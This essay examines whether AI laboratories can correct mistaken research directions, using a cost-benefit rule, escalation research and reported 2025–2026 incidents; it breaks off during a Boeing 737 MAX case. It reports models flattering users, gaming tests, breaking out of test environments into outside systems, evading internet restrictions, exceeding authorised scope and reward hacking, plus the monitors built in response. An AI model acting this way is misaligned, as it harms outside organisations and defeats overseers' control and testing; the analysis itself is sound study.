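# Whether AI laboratories could correct a mistaken research direction once they recognise it

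## What a wrong research direction is and what correcting it takes

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has research directions, meaning lasting choices about what to build and how, such as a training method, a way of keeping models safe or a pace of development. A correction is a change that a laboratory makes because it accepts that an earlier choice was wrong. Adopting a new training method because chips have become cheaper is therefore a change of direction but not a correction.

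These choices are expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, and companies are spending hundreds of billions on the infrastructure to train and run such systems. Training begins with pre-training, the most compute-intensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the developer rewards the model for results on tasks. Until about the start of 2025, most progress came from scaling up pre-training. Since then, more of it has come from the later stages and from letting models use extra computing power while they answer. So laboratories can shift their emphasis quickly when the shift builds on what they already have, but giving something up is harder.

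### Three kinds of error

A research direction can be wrong because it will not reach its goal. In the decades when the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, researchers largely neglected deep learning, in which a network learns from examples. Nearly all of today's leading models rest on deep learning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) attributes the neglect partly to gatekeeping against unpopular research agendas, and cites an argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel processing had become available. For much of the time that the industry was backing the wrong approach, the right one looked like the failure. Poor results may therefore mean that an idea is bad, or that the hardware for it does not exist yet.

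The error can also lie in an unreliable safety method. Laboratories test models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide what safeguards to add. This works only if a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A laboratory could then be wrong to rely on its tests to clear a model for release, even if its product and training method were sound.

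A research direction can also be wrong because its pace or practices are dangerous, even if every model works as intended. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, as telling reporters that if companies keep up their present speed, "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". In the same article, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses a pause and says more powerful systems are essential for progress, while Donald Trump calls the alarm a "hoax".

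These errors become apparent in different ways. A failing approach eventually produces poor results, and the laboratory has its own money at stake. A safety method can fail without anyone noticing, because the laboratory relies on that same method to detect problems. Working too fast may produce no evidence of a mistake until there is an accident, and even then people can blame a careless engineer or a badly configured test rather than the pace.

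### The range of corrections and the five steps

A company can make a small correction, such as withdrawing a faulty update and restoring the previous version. It can pause some training, testing or use, as laboratories did in 2026, but this is a correction only in a limited sense, because the same work may resume unchanged. It can also replace a safety method or slow its releases permanently. The largest correction is to abandon an approach around which it has hired its staff and built its data centres.

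Management researchers have studied the larger corrections mostly in failing computer projects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* draws on more than 40 of them. One was a child-support system for California, which began in 1992 as a three-year contract worth $75.5 million; by 1995 the estimated cost had reached $260 million and the system was still unfinished. This pattern, in which managers put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, is called escalation of commitment. The article uses the automated baggage system at Denver's airport to identify four stages in the way out: managers recognise the problem, re-examine their chosen course, search for an alternative and carry out an exit. The article applies these stages to redirecting a project as well as abandoning it, so they fit most of the range above.

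For a laboratory it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into five steps:

1. Detect. Someone notices that results, tests or incidents do not fit what the direction was supposed to deliver.
2. Accept. The people responsible agree that the direction is at fault, and do not put the trouble down to bad luck or poor execution.
3. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so chooses an alternative, which may be simply to stop.
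4. Move people and computing power. Researchers join other projects, and chips that served the old direction serve the new one.
5. Keep to the change. The laboratory holds its new course after attention has faded, a rival has released something impressive or a deadline has come near.

A correction can fail at any of these steps, and success at one is little evidence that the next will succeed. Engineers may detect a fault that executives never accept, or a chief executive may announce a decision while the computing budget stays the same. The fifth step has no counterpart among the four stages from Denver because an airport with a working baggage system has little reason to go back to the broken one, whereas a laboratory that has slowed down can speed up again any week.

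Another difference from ordinary computer projects makes the first two steps harder. The California contract had a delivery date and a price, so anyone could see that it had missed both, but a research direction usually has neither. It also tends to produce partial successes, and each one is a reason to go on a little longer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing of a correction matters as much as the steps. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*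 (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908, designers could have altered the car or its use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or air pollution as social problems. The harms are now plain, but the change needed is enormous.

A technology becomes hard to correct once it is entrenched. Other technologies, skills and habits develop around it, until changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the result as a tension between knowledge and control, because the spread that reveals a technology's effects also entrenches it.

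Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, a point that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) emphasises when it applies the dilemma to AI. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since they leave less to write off. Genus and Stirling summarise the features he listed as making a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He had found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI has at least the last two to a high degree. A company can replace a trained model overnight because it is software, but a data centre built to train such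 models is closer to a power station in how hard it is to replace.

Croy raises a serious objection. Staying flexible costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can say how much flexibility is worth buying. If the harms of the car were unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring for them. He adds that when time is short, as in a race to be first to market, a less flexible path can be more reasonable. He answers that developers are rarely either wholly ignorant or certain of what will happen, and that while they are uncertain they should make some, but not necessarily all, of the options they pursue easy to correct. This seems right for AI laboratories, which have had incidents and test results to learn from well before the technology has finished spreading. They can judge how likely a direction is to be wrong without knowing that it is.

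### A simple decision rule

Suppose a laboratory has such a view. Let p be the chance that its direction is wrong, and L the loss to everyone if the direction is wrong and the laboratory continues. The laboratory bears only a share of that loss, s, which lies between 0 and 1. Changing course costs it C, in cancelled work, retraining and delay. It also loses F to rivals, who win customers and staff while it turns around. A laboratory that looks only to its own interest changes course when

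p × s × L > C + F

The left side is the loss the laboratory can expect to avoid, and the right side is what it spends. The values p = 0.3, L = 100, s = 0.2, C = 5 and F = 4 are invented and only illustrate how the rule works.

| Whose decision | Expected loss avoided | Cost of changing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, rivals continue | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Continues |
| Laboratory, rivals change too | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Changes |
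| Society, in either case | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 5 | Wants the change |

F drops out of society's sum because it is a transfer from the laboratory to its rivals. The laboratory that continues here has calculated correctly. It recognises a 30 per cent chance of a serious error but continues because four-fifths of the damage would fall on other people, while it alone would bear the losses from changing direction.

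With the same numbers, the laboratory acting alone changes course once p passes 0.45. The threshold falls to 0.25 if its rivals change too, and for society it is 0.05. Better detection would therefore help, but over a wide range of probabilities the laboratory could detect the problem well and still not act.

The share s also explains why some errors are easier to correct than others. When an approach simply doesn't work, most of the loss falls on the company that paid for it. With L = 40 and s = 0.9, also invented, and the other values unchanged, the left side is 10.8 and the right side is 9. The laboratory therefore changes course alone, although the total loss is less than half as large as before. Dangerous safety methods and a dangerous pace put more of the loss on outsiders, so they are harder to correct.

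Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that s is already large in practice. Cyprus Mail quotes him as saying that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. His argument is reasonable for moderate harms, and raising s from 0.2 to just over 0.3 would be enough to change the lone laboratory's decision in the example. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning that they lack the assets to compensate their victims in full, and notes that large firms can be among them. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that being judgment-proof affects how firms behave. Once a disaster exceeds what a laboratory can pay, the laboratory's share of the loss shrinks as the disaster gets worse. If it can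 pay out at most 20, then s × L stays at 20 whether the total loss is 100 or 1,000. The laboratory's side of the calculation remains 6, while society's rises from 30 to 300.

In a race, even a catastrophe that would also destroy the laboratory may not bring s back up, since the laboratory would suffer the same catastrophe if a rival caused it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a single value for p, and nobody has one. An Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction above 10 per cent in the same weeks that the president of the United States was calling such fears invented. Smaller disagreements matter too. If rivals also change, the laboratory in the example would change course at an estimate of 0.3 but continue at 0.2, by 4 against 5. The people who make the estimate are often the people who chose the direction, and Collingridge thought experts with a stake in a technology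 were too optimistic about it. Waiting for firmer evidence also has risks. Governments face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", because early action may be ineffective or harmful and late action may leave people exposed.

A company also does not decide as one person. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said he was joining former colleagues who had found the current path "unacceptable". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement. Robinson and the executives who stayed had presumably seen much of the same evidence. They may have disagreed about p, or about how much weight to give losses outside the company, and the rule has no term for whose judgement prevails.

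The last and most serious omission is that some losses are permanent. The rule weighs a loss against a cost as if both were sums of money that someone could later repay. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards. If a laboratory stops and turns out to have been too cautious, it has usually lost time and money and can start again. Economists who study irreversible investment conclude that this asymmetry makes waiting valuable, so a firm should sometimes hold off even when the expected return is positive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that result for ordinary investments but argues that the prospect of coming second can eliminate most of the value of waiting.

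## What laboratories did after recognised failures in 2025 and 2026

If the decision rule is right, laboratories will correct a mistake quickly and on their own when they lose little by doing so, and hesitate when they would lose a lot and the harm falls mostly on other people. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn, paused or delayed enough work to allow a rough check of this prediction. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own posts and from journalists they briefed, so it is more reliable about what they stopped than about why.

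### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

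The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After pre-training, the company trains a model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that score well on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

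A small shift in the weights on reward signals can make training favour flattery over candour. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings carry the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal carries 70 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

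Before the launch, some of the expert testers who spend time with each OpenAI model said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in the release process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In terms of the five steps, people inside OpenAI had partly detected the fault before release, but those in charge did not accept it until the public had the model.

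Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when metrics look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases. It did not commit to ending training on users' ratings, which it still described as often useful.

In August 2025 OpenAI reversed a different decision under pressure from users. The company launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o and other older models from consumer accounts the same day, without notice (Willison, 2025). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Users protested again when OpenAI moved to retire the model early in 2026. During an interview with Altman, a podcast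 host told listeners that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in (Fortune, 2026).

GPT-4o's return shows how customers can make a product hard to withdraw. The faulty update had been public for a few days, and an earlier version was ready to replace it. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months, and some people had become attached to it. Its return did not undo the April correction, because OpenAI had not removed the model to stop flattery.

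### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach

The failures of 2026 were more serious. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July several of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four unnamed services. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its agents' involvement to 20 July. OpenAI therefore took a week to learn what its models had done, and by then Hugging Face had already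 made the intrusion public.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company stopped work in stages. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one by one.

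In a separate case, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

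OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced this only on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes an earlier pause in staff access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that the company's evaluations had not caught.

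Work could resume once it met new rules. OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended automated monitoring from only the work it considered highest-risk to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that this expense could eventually raise prices.

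On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later. On 3 September it released the current version as GPT-6 Astra. The company said it had built the model on its largest training run to date, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

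OpenAI has been less clear about its reasons. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically, but its post that day named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work urgent. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. Forlini adds that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level, so the company had already promised at least part of what it presented as pacing.

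### Anthropic's halted evaluations and training

On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The cases happened because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Staff found them by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. Some of the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of the institute's own tests. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

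Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. For several weeks it also stopped training them in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 1 September, most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some high-risk environments were still off, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that Anthropic had also resumed its own tests but had given no date for resuming the external ones.

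Some of the changes were meant to last. Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to leave the test environment and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had moved about 150 product engineers onto security work since early April, before it had disclosed any of the incidents. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward it.

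KTVU lists similar incidents at other laboratories, including one at Meta in August and three at Google in May. Google disclosed its cases only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired, so a company can know about a failure for some time before outsiders can ask how it responded.

### OpenAI's second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's August safeguards did not prevent another incident. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September, 23 days after the large run had restarted, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models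 After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead tied the wider pause to incidents over the summer.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The interruption lasted eleven days counted from the incident, though the wider pause may have lasted only six, from 25 September to 1 October. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before training restarted.

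On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that assess AI risks, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Training had resumed before outsiders could confirm that the reported weaknesses were gone.

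During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). KTVU attributes the decision of 28 September to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Less than a month earlier, the company had praised GPT-6 Astra as far better than an older model at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement did not carry over dependably to the next version. The tests and the people running them still worked as intended, and OpenAI stopped the release before the public had the model, whereas in April 2025 it had overruled its testers.

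### Anthropic's delayed pre-training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused it. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

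Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remain available. Research also continues, and the company plans to move more of it into restricted computing clusters. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

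One account, the CNN report *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, published by Scripps News, reports that Anthropic was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. It adds that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones, so any pause must have been recent or narrow.

Anthropic's October filing for its share offering had also disclosed a delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had put off pre-training a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. This was probably the same delay, since both accounts concern the pre-training of a new model and cite the security of its weights, and "more than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". The dates are also compatible,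 because a company preparing to start in November could easily have changed its plans by October.

The accounts do not match exactly. NDTV describes training as already paused, which suggests an earlier interruption, and Amodei called the decision recent at the end of November. He also gave alignment as a reason, which is missing from the report on the filing. If there were two delays to the same model, its pre-training has slipped by more than ten weeks in total. But neither account mentions a second delay, and a single delay is the simpler explanation for both.

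### The cases compared

| Case and trigger | Who found the fault | Discovery to action | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: flattery | Users and OpenAI staff, after release | Same day | The update, for good | Earlier GPT-4o | Behaviour can block a launch |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025: protests | Users | One day | The removal, for about six months | GPT-5 | Promise of notice before removal |
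| OpenAI, July–August 2026: Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber ability | Hugging Face; OpenAI's tests of Astra | Immediate for some tool use; one day for Astra | Some reinforcement learning, two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer 2026: unauthorised access during tests | Anthropic staff; UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Riskier training environments, several weeks or longer; external cyber tests, no end date | Lower-risk training | Blocking monitor, less internet access, new tests |
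| OpenAI, September 2026: unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | Up to five days for the wider pause | Most capable models, six to eleven days | Less capable models | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI researchers | Unclear | Planned October release, shelved | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November 2026: higher safety standard | No incident, by Amodei's account | Does not apply | Pre-training, at least six weeks | Current models, research | Restricted clusters, more staff on safety |

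OpenAI and Anthropic could both act within a day or two once they accepted that something was wrong. Most of the delay came before that. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's review reached back to tests from April. Detection had improved by September, since OpenAI contained the new incident itself and its researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra before release.

### Changes of direction and repairs

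None of these cases led a laboratory to abandon a way of building AI. OpenAI replaced the April 2025 update but continued to use reinforcement learning with rewards drawn partly from users' preferences. In 2026 it repaired its training environments for agents, then went back to training agents. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had held back, under stricter rules. After the September pause, the same kind of training also resumed, but without an internet connection.

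The pauses affected training methods, though not deeply. Nolan reports that both companies traced part of the trouble to their reinforcement learning environments. A model can learn to cheat or cause harm to earn its rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. Removing the bad environments is the right correction if the fault lies in particular environments or in how they score answers, but if it lies in training ever more capable agents to maximise scores, repairs will have to improve as the models do. Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This weakens any claim that repairs have solved the problem, though it does not show that reinforcement learning is a mistaken direction.

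*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August measures, treats the pause in the riskiest environments as a sign that Anthropic had noticed what its models were learning from their training data. On this reading, the company had accepted that the training itself was at fault, as well as the containment around it. However, the correction covered only some environments and did not change the training method.

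Part of the reason may be that neither company had another method ready. In April 2025 OpenAI could return to a version that people had already used, but in August 2026 there was no equally capable agent, trained in a safer way, that either company could switch to. A laboratory without an alternative can only stop or carry on, and a short stop gives it time to make carrying on safer. This is an inference from what the companies did, since they have not published the options they considered.

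Anthropic's delay came closest to changing a direction, in this case the pace of development. The company raised the standard that its next model must meet before training starts, and it moved people out of the teams that make models more capable. Reassigning a senior technical leader is harder to reverse than stopping a computing job, because the leader takes on a new project and often new colleagues. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August. Anthropic's slowdown will have been temporary if pre-training starts in January and the reassigned staff return, but lasting if the model after that and later generations must also meet the higher standard before training begins.

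The record fits the decision rule reasonably well. OpenAI quickly reversed an update that was annoying its own customers, because OpenAI bore most of the loss and the update was easy to undo. The breaches of 2026 harmed outsiders, and the companies responded with limited pauses. But the rule does not easily explain why Anthropic delayed an expensive training run when no incident had forced it to. Amodei may give more weight to harm to others than a purely self-interested company would, or he may expect gains in security, reputation or influence over future laws to outweigh the losses from the delay.

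### Critics and the companies' reply

Critics of the summer pauses objected that most work had continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but "neither is stopping." Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the incidents. That pause was probably under way when Anthropic spoke to Axios, in which case it was describing such a pause as unnecessary while carrying out a smaller one.

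Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His point holds even if every pause was sincere, because OpenAI announced its two-week pause after the event, and each company chose what counted as dangerous and when it was safe to resume. Anyone relying on the companies to correct their next mistake has to trust them to make those choices well again.

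Another suspicion is that the companies were seeking publicity. Nolan notes that both were preparing share offerings while appearing to compete over which took safety more seriously. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing". The company might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway, in which case it would have presented a normal gap between runs as a sacrifice. Other commenters replied that a false public claim would invite whistleblowers and damage the company's reputation for little gain, and that moving researchers out of capability work was itself a sacrifice. An outside assessor could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's original training schedule with how it used its chips during those six weeks.

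The companies reply that their pauses set them back and that a complete stop would be worse. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely.

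The cost of the pause is fair evidence against the charge that nothing happened. It doesn't refute Adler's criticism, because an expensive pause can still be arbitrary. It also doesn't show that the pause was long enough. OpenAI spent heavily on safeguards in August and had another incident in September.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi, who thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, says Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise that situation and then act on it. The corrections of 2025 and 2026 offer only limited reassurance, because most began with something concrete, such as a bad product, a breach or a failed test. To conclude that the whole enterprise had become too dangerous, people would have to generalise from many such problems, including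 ones they had already fixed.

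## From warning to decision

Research on failing projects helps explain why people get stuck at acceptance, the second of the five steps. But warnings can be false, and a laboratory that changed course at every warning would struggle to finish its projects.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

Barry Staw reported the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company whose earnings were falling. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million for product development. The other half read that a previous officer had made the choice. The students then saw the next five years' results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

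Students who had picked the losing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division chosen first received between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The company had already spent the same amount in every case, so past spending can't explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification, saying that students who felt responsible for a bad result put in more money to prove they had been right.

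Later researchers have not reproduced this reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no sign that responsibility mattered. Their participants put more money into whichever product was doing better. However, they left out one step, in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their first choice. That step may matter for AI companies, because a chief executive who has spent years telling staff and investors why an approach will work has justified it far more publicly than any student did. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw, from a replication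 whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance.

Psychologists also disagree about why people keep investing in a failing choice. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit someone else's choice include both supporters and sceptics. The choosers would then invest more even if none of them needed to save face. If this is right, replacing the head of a failing programme with another believer would do little to stop a laboratory from continuing to invest in it.

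Responsibility is only one influence. Schoorman and Holahan (1996), in *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of decades of such research, grouped the causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. They linked escalation to money already spent, personal responsibility, threats to a manager's self-image and situations in which continuing served the manager better than the company.

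### What the experiments show about companies

A role-play can show that responsibility alone changes what some people do with imaginary money. It gives little evidence of how strong the effect is in a company, where managers have real budgets and careers, and colleagues who want the money for their own projects.

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm, using a scenario the firm's management helped design. In the scenario, the firm has authorised $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000 of it, and the customer now looks likely to buy from a competitor. The manager can keep the remaining $40,000 or spend it for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Stopping is better on average, because spending the $40,000 has an expected return of only 0.2 × $100,000 =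 $20,000.

The gamble would break even at a 40 per cent chance of success, so a manager with good reason to put the chance at 50 per cent would be right to continue, however much the firm had already spent. Participants in the experiment could not reasonably believe the chance was that high, because the researchers had told them what it was. A laboratory has to estimate for itself the chance that its training method will work. Outsiders cannot tell whether a chief executive is persisting out of pride or because she expects to succeed, and she may not know herself.

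Białek and colleagues cite research from outside experiments on doctors who continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with identical symptoms. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers only experiments, but the 20 it includes show that money already spent has a large effect on decisions to continue, and a larger one when the imagined project involves information technology. Together with the failing computer projects described earlier, this evidence makes escalation a plausible danger for AI companies, though it does not show that any particular decision to continue is an example of escalation.

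### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

An organisation can also accept that a danger is real and still carry on, because it believes a temporary remedy will be enough. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with such a failure, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying.

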